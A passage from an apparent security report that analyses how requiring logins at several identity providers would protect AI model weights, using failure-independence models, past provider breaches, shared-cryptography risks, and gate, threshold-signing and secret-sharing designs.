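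Suppose that each of three accounts has a 1% chance of falling to an attacker within a year. This figure is also invented. If the accounts fall independently, the chance that the attacker gets at least k of n is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j accounts out of n. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* proves that this is an upper limit on an attacker's chance of collecting k accepted signatures, each from a different validator, for one false statement. The proof assumes that he compromises each validator independently, that he cannot forge the signatures of the others, and that those others never support the false statement. For a 2-of-3 rule the sum is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03%. The check would make a successful attack about 34 times less likely than with a single provider.

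The attack-cost argument depends on independence, which security models often assume. For example, *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018) assumes that an attacker finds an unknown flaw in each type of component independently of the others. Littlewood and Strigini say that claims of independent failure are "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct".

Reliability engineers have a simple way to correct for this, called the beta-factor model. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, describe it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The model splits each component's failure rate into two parts:

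λ = λ(independent) + λ(common), with β = λ(common) / λ

An independent failure disables one component, while a common one disables the whole group. If β is 10%, each account's 1% risk consists of 0.9% of its own and 0.1% that it has in common with the others. The chance of losing at least two of three accounts is then

0.1% + 99.9% × [3 × (0.9%)² × 99.1% + (0.9%)³] ≈ 0.12%

This is about four times the independent figure, and most of it comes from the common part. Requiring all three providers would lower it only to 0.10%, because no choice of k can reduce the common part.

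A shared laptop is a worse problem. Suppose the accounts are independent, but the employee uses them all from one laptop that also has a 1% chance of being compromised, which would expose every account. The attacker then succeeds 1.03% of the time against a 2-of-3 rule and 1.99% of the time against one provider used from the same laptop.

| Assumption | One provider | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
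| Accounts fall independently | 1.00% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| A tenth of each account's risk is common | 1.00% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Independent accounts, plus a 1% risk to the laptop | 1.99% | 1.03% | 1.00% |

The same 2-of-3 rule thus divides the risk by about 34, 8 or 2, depending on what the accounts have in common. Even halving the risk is a gain, but a much smaller one than you would expect from the number of providers.

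Lagos and Ávila put β at roughly 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where the components share an environment, design or maintenance. They use 50% for their "stressed" scenario. The laptop example is already at that level, since about half of each account's 1.99% risk comes from the laptop. Engineers can also estimate β by grading a design's defences. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies a method of this kind to digital control systems in nuclear power plants. Engineers look up points for eight aspects of the design, add them and divide the total by 51,000. The resulting β ranges from 0.001 for a design with the best grade on every aspect to 0.3 for one with the worst.

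Neither range can safely be applied to identity providers. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers generally have plenty of data on how often a component fails but very little on failures with a common cause. That describes equipment that fails by accident, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for a common cause because exploiting it takes less work than compromising each provider separately.

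Accounts can also fall together when they have no component in common. Littlewood and Strigini show this with two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. Some attacks are harder to detect than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a detector misses attack x, and let Q be the average of θ over all the attacks it might face. Then

P(both miss) = Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

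The covariance is positive if attacks that get past one detector tend to get past the other as well. The same is true of accounts. Suppose that nine attackers in ten have no chance against any account, while the tenth has a 10% chance against each, independently. Each account still has an average risk of 1%. But the chance of losing two particular accounts is 0.1%, ten times the product of their average risks, and a 2-of-3 rule fails 0.28% of the time instead of 0.03%. AI companies face this kind of mix, from amateurs to intelligence agencies.

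The covariance can also be negative if each provider is strong where the others are weak. A company choosing two providers might therefore do better with a pair whose weaknesses differ than with the two that score highest individually.

A 2-of-3 rule is worse than a single provider when an attacker's chance against each account, p, is above one half, because 3p²(1 − p) + p³ is then larger than p. An attacker with a 70% chance against each account has a 78% chance of getting at least two of three. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, find the same reversal for a motor controller with three encrypted channels, two of which an attacker has to compromise. If more than half of the encryption products on the market have a fatal flaw, buying three different ones makes the attacker more likely to compromise two channels. Against the most capable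 states, a company would have to require all three providers to be sure of an improvement, and at 70% each the attacker would still have a 34% chance of success.

Gashi and colleagues also calculate how much work a second encryption key adds for an attacker who finds keys by trying them one after another. To be certain of success, the attacker needs twice the effort that one key would require. For a 20% chance, he needs more than three times the effort, and for a 2% chance almost ten times. A second key therefore adds little work when the first is weak, and more as the first becomes harder to find. The calculation assumes that finding one key doesn't help to find the next, which is optimistic for accounts that belong to one person.

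### The price in availability

Requiring more providers also gives the legitimate employee more ways to lose access. Suppose each provider works 99.9% of the time and outages are independent. One provider is then down for about 9 hours a year. A 3-of-3 rule works only when all three providers do, which is 99.7% of the time, so the employee is locked out for about 26 hours a year. A 2-of-3 rule works 99.9997% of the time, which reduces the lockout to less than two minutes a year.

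These figures make 2-of-3 look like the better trade-off, but outages can have common causes too. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from events that stop all three, access under the 2-of-3 rule is unavailable for about 54 minutes a year, which is still far less than with one provider.

No login rule is best in every situation. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, count a rule as successful when the rightful user has enough credentials to pass and the attacker does not. They prove that, for any two different rules that combine credentials with "and" and "or", each succeeds in some case where the other fails. For example, a thief who steals the GitLab and Google accounts defeats a 2-of-3 rule but not a rule that requires Microsoft alone. To choose between rules, a company has to estimate how likely each credential is to be lost or stolen.

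Outages may also lead a company to lower k. After a few of those 26 hours, a company with a 3-of-3 rule might let staff in with two identities whenever one provider is down. An attacker can wait for an outage or try to cause one, so the effective k is the smallest number of identities the company ever accepts. In the invented example, ignoring the laptop, an outage at the provider that costs 50 to compromise would reduce the cost of an attack from 80 to 30. If the help desk restores access for anyone who can show one identity, the attack costs 10 even without an outage.

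## Whether identity providers fail independently

In the invented example, a 2-of-3 rule lost most of its benefit once the accounts shared a laptop. Real accounts can also share a mailbox, phone number, signature algorithm, hosting company or government. Nobody has the data to estimate a beta factor (the share of failures with a common cause) for identity providers, but past failures show which of these shared dependencies matter.

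### Failures at a single provider

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group affiliated with the Chinese government, read the e-mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's systems also accepted tokens signed with this key for company mailboxes. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024) concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage. When the Board reported, the company still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

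The strongest argument for requiring a second provider is the risk of a stolen signing key. The thief can forge an employee's token without a password, and the employee can do nothing to prevent it. But a Microsoft key cannot sign a Google or GitLab token, so under a 2-of-3 rule Storm-0558, the group that used a stolen Microsoft key, would still have needed a second valid identity.

Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder read files belonging to 134 customers in the support system of Okta, a company that sells login services to other companies. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic that customers had uploaded for troubleshooting. These recordings contained session tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and the intruder used them to take over the Okta sessions of five customers. Okta later found that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses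 of everyone who used the support system.

A second identity provider protects against a stolen Okta session only if it does not depend on Okta. At many companies, staff log in to their Google and Microsoft accounts through Okta. Google then issues a token with a genuine Google signature, but only Okta has checked the employee's identity. A system that counts signatures would count two providers, so an attacker with a stolen Okta session could meet a two-provider requirement.

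In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw (CVE-2025-55241) in Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organizations. Microsoft's services used an undocumented kind of token to act for users when communicating with each other, and an old programming interface failed to check which organization such a token came from. Mollema could request a token in his own test organization and use it to act as an administrator in someone else's. He wrote in *One Token to Rule Them All* (2025) that this probably worked against every Entra customer outside the separate government clouds. An administrator can reset passwords and so log in as any employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had abused it. Here again, the flaw would not have compromised an account at an unconnected provider.

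The second provider must also be secure when the first one fails. In January 2024 GitLab disclosed CVE-2023-7028, a flaw that let an attacker receive the password-reset e-mail for someone else's account. Two-factor login would have protected the account, and GitLab found no abuse on the sites it runs. GitLab dated the flaw to 1 May 2023, about two weeks before Storm-0558 started reading mail. Microsoft and GitLab are the two providers in SOAP's prototypes, and their serious but unrelated flaws went unnoticed long enough to overlap for several weeks. Any estimate of a provider's yearly risk has to include undiscovered flaws.

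The same attackers also target several providers. In early 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, broke into the computer of a support engineer employed by an Okta contractor, and also compromised an employee account at Microsoft. Neither break-in let the group sign tokens, and Okta eventually concluded that the group had reached only two of its customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board also connected Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign against Google and other companies. These cases fit the covariance that Littlewood and Strigini describe.

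### Three accounts that reduce to one

Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes, where other services send password-reset links. If Alice recovers her GitLab account through her Microsoft mailbox, a failure at Microsoft compromises both accounts.

An ordinary set of accounts can collapse completely. In the diagram below, whoever controls an item can take over everything beneath it.

```
Alice's phone number
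  └─ a code sent by text resets her Google account
       ├─ "Sign in with Google" opens her GitLab account
       └─ a reset link sent to Gmail opens her Microsoft account
```

If all three of Alice's accounts can be recovered with only a text message, an attacker who persuades the phone company to move her number to his SIM card can pass a 3-of-3 rule. The phone company was no longer a point of failure for the model weights because the AI company runs the check itself, but recovery by text message makes it one again.

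Researchers have measured both kinds of link. *Email as a Master Key* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2018) examined account recovery on 239 heavily used websites and found that most relied on e-mail. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) tested five American prepaid carriers and found that all five used identity checks an attacker could easily defeat. It also reviewed more than 140 websites that used phone numbers for authentication, and on 17 of them control of the number alone was enough to take over an account. These results are several years old and concern consumer accounts, which usually have weaker recovery rules than accounts managed by an employer.

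David Basin, one of SOAP's two designers, had earlier worked on a way to find such chains. *User Account Access Graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues, 2019) draws a person's accounts, devices and passwords as points, with arrows from each one to whatever it helps unlock. Following the arrows backwards from an account shows every combination of things that would open it. The group later used the method in interviews with 20 people, reported in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (2022).

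An AI company would have trouble drawing this graph from the tokens it receives. An ID token doesn't have to record how the provider checked the user, and it doesn't list the phone number or address that could be used to reset the account. The company would have to manage the accounts itself or inspect the settings with each employee, and settings can change after an inspection.

Managed accounts can also fail together because they depend on the company's internet domain. If all three of Alice's accounts use her work address, whoever controls the domain can redirect her mail and request resets. In 2025 Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security bought a failed startup's domain, recreated its staff's e-mail accounts and used "Sign in with Google" to enter services the staff had used. An AI company still in business will guard its domain better, but requiring three providers doesn't make the domain any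 safer.

### Shared cryptography

A weakness in a signature algorithm could affect providers that share no owner, mailbox or phone number. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies' current assessment was that these advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

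Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers and approved by the American standards agency NIST.

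Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithm is weak from the NSA's technical advice. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography outside its approved lists, including every elliptic curve except the two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. Many signatures are based on elliptic curves, and P-256 is one of the most widely used curves. Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that P-256 and its relative Curve25519 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA didn't flag RSA, an older method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

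However, the NSA had already called for P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in earlier guidance, so the list might have looked the same without any discovery, as Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, and that leaving another off the list does not make it insecure. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA doesn't say in the guidance that any of the flagged algorithms has been broken or weakened.

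Schneier (2026) provided better evidence the next day in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, writing that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken and that other things were safe for now. He stressed that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that both companies announced on 4 December that they were moving their browsers away from P-256 certificates, although Mozilla said it had no inside information. P-256 therefore looks like the most likely candidate, but no public paper describes the attack or the resources it needs.

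It is harder to judge whether RSA is affected. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had been briefed and told engineers to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. That may be a planning precaution, since Schneier's source contradicts it and the NSA still accepts RSA. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that the discovery does not affect RSA.

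The difference matters because identity providers mostly sign ID tokens with RSA. Google, Microsoft, Okta and GitLab all use RS256, an RSA signature that is OpenID Connect's default. Google and Microsoft use 2,048-bit keys, which NSA guidance allows only for some legacy systems.

| Algorithm | Where a login depends on it | What an attacker who broke it could do |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | ID tokens from Google and Microsoft | Forge tokens from both, using only their published keys |
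| P-256 | Many web certificates and most passkeys | Pose as a provider's website; answer a passkey challenge if he also knows the passkey's public key |
| ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature | The planned replacement for both | Forge signatures from every provider that had switched to it |

A practical attack on 2,048-bit RSA would be the worst common cause of failure for a k-of-n rule. An attacker who could calculate the providers' private keys from their public keys could sign as many tokens as the rule required, in any employee's name, without access to the providers' systems.

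Factoring has recently become easier, though it remains far from that point. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. Weis said that many organizations with large fleets of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

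Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit number, and a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit one. These figures come from the standard estimate for the number field sieve, the fastest published factoring method for ordinary computers. Faster chips and better software won't close that gap soon, but a new mathematical method might. AI companies have just shown that their models can find weaknesses of that kind.

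A break of P-256 would help an attacker less directly. The AI company's checking system downloads each provider's public keys over an encrypted web connection and relies on a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and software normally accepts one from any authority it trusts. If an attacker could forge the signature of a single trusted authority that uses P-256, he could make false certificates for both Google's and Microsoft's sites, whatever algorithms those companies use themselves. If he could also redirect the checking system's traffic, he could supply his own public keys and sign tokens with the matching private keys.

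More than 60 certificate authorities use P-256, and just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to figures AsiaOne took from the certificate search engine CTLogs.dev. Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). That protects people browsing with Chrome, but a company's checking system is usually a separate program with its own list of trusted authorities, which the company has to update itself. Valsorda says that, in general, authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable authority remains on the list.

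Signatures used for login are less exposed to future attacks than encryption is. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, but an ID token is worthless once it expires. The attacker needs a working attack at the time of the login, so replacing the signature algorithm before such an attack exists is enough.

However, moving every provider to ML-DSA could create a new common cause of failure, because one discovery about the algorithm would affect them all. The NSA's advice initially surprised Schneier because cryptographers have studied the post-quantum algorithms for less time than the old ones. In the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. According to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*, the attack beats existing methods only at key sizes much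 larger than those in use, and is considerably slower at current sizes. It has no practical consequences yet, but it is a reason not to rely on one algorithm everywhere.

An AI company can't make these changes alone. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, but Google, Microsoft and GitLab decide when to change the keys that sign their tokens.

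### Shared law and suppliers

A government can sometimes order a provider to hand over secrets that an attacker would have to steal. In 2013 an American court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted e-mail service, to hand over the private keys that protected its web traffic. Its founder eventually complied and then closed the service. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the British government more recently issued Apple with a notice demanding access to its British customers' data, after an earlier notice that had covered customers anywhere. Neither case involved forging a login, but a government that can order a company to hand over a TLS key or customer data could presumably also order an identity provider to sign a token.

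Google, Microsoft, Okta and GitLab are all American companies, so a single legal system has power over all of them. This may matter less for an American AI company, because the US government could serve an order on the company itself and would not need to impersonate an employee. The danger is greater for a company in another country, whose access to its own models would depend on providers subject to foreign courts.

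Choosing a provider from a different country solves this only if the country is trustworthy. A state that wants the weights would already have one of the k tokens through the provider it hosts, and under a 2-of-3 rule it would need only one more.

Some providers that look separate share an owner or a host. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and both offer OpenID Connect logins. Okta bought its competitor Auth0 in 2021. GitLab moved its public site from Microsoft's cloud to Google's in 2018. As a result, the two providers in SOAP's prototypes no longer share a host, but GitLab and Google now do.

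Suppose a company requires three of five identity providers to approve access: Microsoft, LinkedIn, Google, GitLab and Okta. If a deep failure at Microsoft could also reach LinkedIn, and one at Google's cloud could reach GitLab, two failures would be enough for an attacker to pass the check, which is consistent with He and Yu's bound. Whether a failure would spread that far depends on how the companies separate their systems, which outsiders can't see.

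Outages reveal some of these dependencies. When Google's cloud failed on 12 June 2025, part of Cloudflare's storage failed with it, and for about two and a half hours nobody could complete a new identity-based login through Cloudflare Access, which companies use to guard internal applications. An outage locks people out rather than letting thieves in, but a company may relax its rule during one, and an attacker who knows about the shared host can tell when that may have happened.

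### What independence would require

Providers with different names may not be independent, so the company would have to find out who owns each one, whose cloud it runs on, and whether it authenticates staff itself or relies on another provider on the list. A provider that passes on another's decision should not count as a separate one.

Account recovery deserves the most attention because accounts are often linked through it, and attackers can exploit those links without unusual skill. No account on the list should be usable to reset another, and no phone number or mailbox should be usable to reset two. An employee could recover each account with a different hardware key or a code kept on paper in a safe. This would slow recovery, and a company that made it too slow would face pressure to let the help desk bypass the process.

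Getting different signature algorithms is harder, because the providers choose them. A company could look for one provider that signs with ML-DSA and another that uses a large RSA key. It would have to require both, because a 2-of-3 rule would let an attacker avoid the stronger one. The company would also have to protect the connection it uses to get the providers' public keys, or store known keys and review each change.

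Using identity providers in different jurisdictions helps against legal orders, provided that none of those jurisdictions belongs to a likely attacker. This is probably the least urgent condition for an American company worried about foreign spies, and a more serious one for a European or Asian company that uses only American providers.

Microsoft and GitLab, the pair that Linker and Basin tested, have separate owners and now separate hosts. They sign with the same type of algorithm and are subject to the same country's courts. Alice's settings determine whether one account can reset the other. SOAP never checks these settings, though she could correct them in a few minutes.

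## How a several-provider check on access could be built

For model weights, a program called the gate would make the decision that SOAP leaves to Bob. The gate needs a list of Alice's accounts and how many of them she must log in to, both fixed before she makes any request. It also has to tie each login to a particular request, because a token that only identifies Alice would work as well for copying a model as for reading a log file.

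Suppose Alice, an engineer, wants to copy checkpoint 41 to evaluation cluster 7. She has accounts at Microsoft, GitLab and Google, and her company requires her to log in with any two of them. The designs below use published techniques that were not designed for model weights, so the description of how they would work here is this report's own analysis.

### What the gate stores

At enrollment, the company records the provider's name and the subject identifier for each of Alice's accounts. The subject identifier is a code that the provider assigns to the account. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, part of the American standards agency's guidance on digital identity, requires both because two providers could assign the same code to different people. An e-mail address would be a poor substitute for the subject identifier because it can change hands, as it did when Ayrey bought the failed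 startup's domain, whereas OpenID Connect forbids providers to reassign a subject identifier.

Ready-made login software often includes account linking, which lets a user attach several outside identities to one account and log in with any one of them. If the company linked Alice's three identities this way, it would have a 1-of-3 rule. To enforce a higher threshold, the gate needs its own code to count the identities confirmed for the same user and refuse access when there are fewer than k.

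### Tying each login to one request

Where SOAP puts a salted hash of the safety number in the nonce field, the gate can put a salted hash of Alice's request.

1. Alice asks to copy checkpoint 41 to cluster 7. The gate adds her name, a request number and a deadline, and stores the whole record as R.
2. For each provider she uses, the gate generates a random salt s. It sends her browser to the provider's login page with the hash H(R, s) in the nonce field.
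3. The provider logs her in and copies the hash into an ID token, which it signs. The gate collects the token directly from the provider.
4. The gate checks the signature, the issuer, the intended application and the expiry time. It computes H(R, s) again and compares the result with the hash in the token.
5. The gate looks up the account in its list. If tokens from at least two providers name Alice's accounts, it marks the request number as used and carries out R exactly as stored.

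If somebody submits the same tokens with a request to copy checkpoint 42, the hashes won't match. SOAP's security property would allow one approval to count twice, and marking the request as used prevents this. The salt prevents Microsoft from working out which checkpoint Alice wants.

R must have only one possible reading. If the gate joined the numbers without a separator, copying checkpoint 4 to cluster 17 and copying checkpoint 41 to cluster 7 would both become 417, and a token for one would also work for the other. Linker and Basin warn of a similar problem with the two values that SOAP joins in the nonce field, and suggest putting a separator between them.

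However, the provider can't interpret the hash, so Microsoft's page shows Alice that she is logging in to the gate but doesn't mention checkpoint 41. If malicious software on her laptop changes the request before it reaches the gate but still shows her the original, her logins will approve the changed request. She could notice this if the gate also showed the request on a second device, such as her phone.

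### A single gate that checks every token

These steps are already a complete design. An outsider needs valid tokens from two of Alice's three providers, unless he has compromised her browser or the gate. The providers need only offer an ordinary login that accepts a nonce.

An administrator of the gate needs no tokens, because he can bypass all the providers with a single change. He can add his own accounts to Alice's record, set k to zero, replace a provider's public key with his own, or change the code to accept every request. An outsider who takes over the administrator's account can do the same.

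A mistake in the code can have the same effect. OpenPubkey is a system that adds a user's public key to an ID token. In versions of its library before 0.10.0, an attacker could write a token that got past signature verification, according to GitHub's *OPKSSH Vulnerable to Authentication Bypass* (2025). If a gate used one faulty library for every provider, the attacker could forge all k tokens in the same way. Mistakes by the services that accept logins were once very common. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Web Single Sign-On Systems* (Alaca and van Oorschot, 2018) cites a study of more than 600 mobile apps in which about 60% were open to attack because their developers had implemented the login incorrectly. A company guarding model weights would presumably test its gate much more thoroughly than a typical app developer.

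OpenPubkey is another existing login system that doesn't have to trust one provider alone. In *OpenPubkey (Augmenting OpenID Connect with User held Signing Keys)*, Heilman (2023) explains that a user's computer generates a key pair and includes the public key in the nonce. Google then signs a token that contains the user's identity and public key. Cloudflare's *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)* compares this token to a certificate. The user can use the private key to sign messages or connect to a server.

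Someone who stole Google's signing key could attach their own public key to Alice's name. OpenPubkey therefore has an optional cosigner, a separate service that authenticates Alice by multi-factor login and signs its own statement about her. A server that requires both signatures applies a 2-of-2 rule. Heilman says the login stays secure if only one of Google and the cosigner is compromised. But the server checks both signatures itself, so its administrator can bypass both checks.

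Sigstore, a project for signing software, considered a design like OpenPubkey's but decided against it for general use, partly because relying directly on the providers' signing keys adds a lot of complexity and gives attackers more to target. A gate with three providers would have to track three changing sets of keys. The problem is smaller here, though, because the gate checks a token once, within minutes, while people may verify a software signature years later.

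### Several servers that jointly sign an approval

The company could instead divide a signing key among n servers and store the weights on a system that releases them only when it receives an approval signed with that key. Any t of the servers can produce a signature together, but fewer than t cannot.

RSA shows how this is possible. To sign a message m, the owner of a secret exponent d computes mᵈ modulo a public number N. If three servers hold secret numbers a, b and c that add up to d, each can raise m to its own number, and the product of the results is the signature:

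mᵃ × mᵇ × mᶜ = mᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ = mᵈ (mod N)

The servers never bring their numbers together. This simple version needs all three servers, but a more elaborate way of dividing the key would allow any two to be enough.

*PASTA* (Agrawal, Miao and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to identity providers. Any t of its n servers can check a password and issue a token, but fewer than t can't forge a token or test password guesses offline. When a user signs up, the protocol combines the password with a secret divided among the servers to produce a value h, and each server stores a different key derived from h. To log in, the user's computer sends the servers a disguised form of the password. Each server replies with a piece of the information needed to compute h and with its part of the token, which it encrypts with its stored key. With the right password and t replies, the user's computer can compute h,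 decrypt the parts and join them into a token. According to Miao's talk *PASTA*, this takes 1% to 5% longer than using a single server over the internet.

Later designs deal with attackers who break into the servers one at a time. *PESTO* (Baum, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2020) lets the servers replace their parts of the key periodically, so that a part stolen before a replacement is useless with one stolen after it. Ferretti, Magnanini and colleagues, in *On the design of Survivable Distributed Passwordless Authentication and Single Sign-On*, point out that PASTA has no way to replace key parts and relies on a trusted party to set up the keys. PESTO also has a central setup, and nobody can log in while even one of its servers is down. A third protocol, PROTECT, lets the servers create and replace the keys themselves, but they must communicate synchronously.

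Ferretti and colleagues replace the password with a hardware security key. Each server sends a random challenge, Alice's computer combines the challenges, and she touches the key once to sign them all. With five servers, she would otherwise have to touch it five times. Each server then checks that its own challenge is in the signed set. They also describe an attack they call attestation mixing, in which an attacker collects servers' statements from different periods until he has enough. If every statement contains the hash of R, the attacker cannot combine statements about different requests into one approval.

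These protocols divide one identity provider into several servers rather than consulting several providers. All of PASTA's servers check the same password, so a thief who has it can satisfy them all. To require several identities, the AI company would run its own signing servers and have each one check Alice's ID tokens before contributing to the signature.

With joint signing, no administrator of a single signing server could approve a request alone. The storage system's administrator, however, could still bypass the approval requirement by changing the public key it uses to verify approvals or by removing the signature check, and may even be able to read the files straight from the disk.

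### A decryption key divided into shares

Encryption removes some of that remaining power. If the company encrypts checkpoint 41 and keeps the decryption key off the storage system, the system's administrator can copy only unreadable data. Shamir's secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, can divide the key into n shares so that any k of them recover it.

To divide a key S, the company picks a prime number p larger than S and k − 1 random numbers a₁ to aₖ₋₁, which make up the polynomial

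f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

"Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The first holder gets f(1), the second gets f(2), and so on. The key is f(0), which nobody receives. Because f is a polynomial of degree k − 1, any k points determine it, so k holders can compute f(0) together.

For a 2-of-3 rule the polynomial is a straight line. Take S = 11, p = 17 and a₁ = 7:

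- f(1) = 11 + 7 = 18, which leaves 1
- f(2) = 11 + 14 = 25, which leaves 8
- f(3) = 11 + 21 = 32, which leaves 15

The first two holders can recover the key as 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 2 − 8 = −6, which is 11 mod 17. The first holder alone learns nothing about the key from her share of 1, because each possible key would have given her that share for exactly one value of a₁. All 17 keys therefore remain equally likely. A real key would be about 256 bits long.

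The holders can also replace their shares without changing the key by adding a random line that passes through zero. If they add 3x, the shares become 4, 14 and 7, and any two still give 11. A thief who combines the first holder's old share with the second holder's new one gets 2 × 1 − 14 = −12, or 5, which is the wrong key.

Microsoft and Google don't offer to hold shares of a customer's key and release them after a login, so the company would have to set up its own servers to hold the shares, each with a separate administrator. *Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar system built for anonymous logins. Several independent key servers each hold part of a user's private key and release it only after checking the user's login, if necessary at two services, such as Facebook and PayPal. Crypto-Book needs the parts from all the servers, so the key is protected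 as long as one server is honest, but the user is blocked if any server is down.

Each key server requires its own token from each login service. If the servers all accepted the same token, a dishonest one could pass Alice's token to the others and collect the remaining shares in her name. ID tokens can be restricted to one server if the company registers each key server as a separate application. Users then have to approve each token, so Maheswaran and colleagues wrote a browser extension that gives the approvals automatically. A company guarding model weights should probably have users approve each token themselves, since anything that can operate such an extension could collect all the shares.

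The company also has to decide which tokens each holder checks. Suppose one holder checks Microsoft, another GitLab and the last Google. An attacker who has taken over the first holder and stolen Alice's GitLab account gets two shares. If every holder instead requires tokens from two providers, the same attacker gets only one share. To get two, he would have to take over two holders or steal two of Alice's accounts. This stronger arrangement requires at least four tokens for each request, two for each of two holders.

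When enough holders agree, the machine that does the copying should put the key together. If the key were put together on Alice's laptop, she could use it for purposes that R doesn't mention. The holders can encrypt their shares so that only the copying machine can read them. The administrator of that machine might still be able to save the key, so each checkpoint needs its own key. Re-encrypting the checkpoint afterwards helps only if nobody has already copied the encrypted file.

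All three designs fail if an attacker controls Alice's browser while she logs in. Otherwise, under the 2-of-3 rule, they compare as follows. The last two rows assume that every server demands tokens from two providers.

| Design | What an outsider must take | What one administrator can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Single gate | Two of Alice's accounts, or the gate | The gate's administrator can bypass every provider |
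| Joint signing | Two accounts, two signing servers, or the storage system | A signing server's administrator can supply one part of a signature; the storage administrator can ignore signatures |
| Divided key | Two accounts, two share holders, or the machine that assembles the key | A holder's administrator can release or destroy one share; the copying machine's administrator can take keys as it uses them |

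Dividing the key gives the strongest protection against administrators, but only for weights in storage. A machine that runs a model needs the decrypted weights in memory, and its administrator may be able to copy them without asking any share holder. The design therefore suits archived checkpoints and unreleased models better than a model that serves customers all day. It also depends on keeping the holders separate. If one team can install new software on all three, it has the same power as the administrator of a single gate.

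### NIST's alternative to a second provider

American federal guidance deals with a compromised identity provider differently. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels of assurance for federated logins, none of which requires a second provider. At the highest level, FAL3, the user must present a second proof directly to the service, usually with a hardware key. The guidelines also allow a service to demand more for sensitive actions, such as changing a dam's flow rates, than for viewing the dam's status.

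The second proof can take two forms. With a bound authenticator, the company itself records which hardware key belongs to Alice. An attacker with a stolen Microsoft signing key could forge her token but would still lack her hardware key. With a holder-of-key assertion, the token specifies the key she must use. This makes a stolen token useless without that key, but if the company has no other evidence of which key is Alice's, an attacker who can forge tokens can specify his own key.

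The same caution applies to tokens issued under Hardt and Heilman's OpenID key-binding draft. The draft lets the company choose how Alice's computer proves that it holds the private key, so the computer could sign R as proof. This would tie the request to her device and identity, which would help if the token had to pass from a login page to a separate storage system.

A bound hardware key seems a better first step than a second provider. It would stop an attacker like Storm-0558, adds no account that an attacker could reset by e-mail, and doesn't depend on a second provider being online. The key can also sign a challenge that contains the hash of R. A second provider would still help if somebody stole the hardware key and compromised the first provider. Neither measure restrains the administrator of a single gate, who can register a new key as easily as a new account.

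### Enrollment and lost accounts

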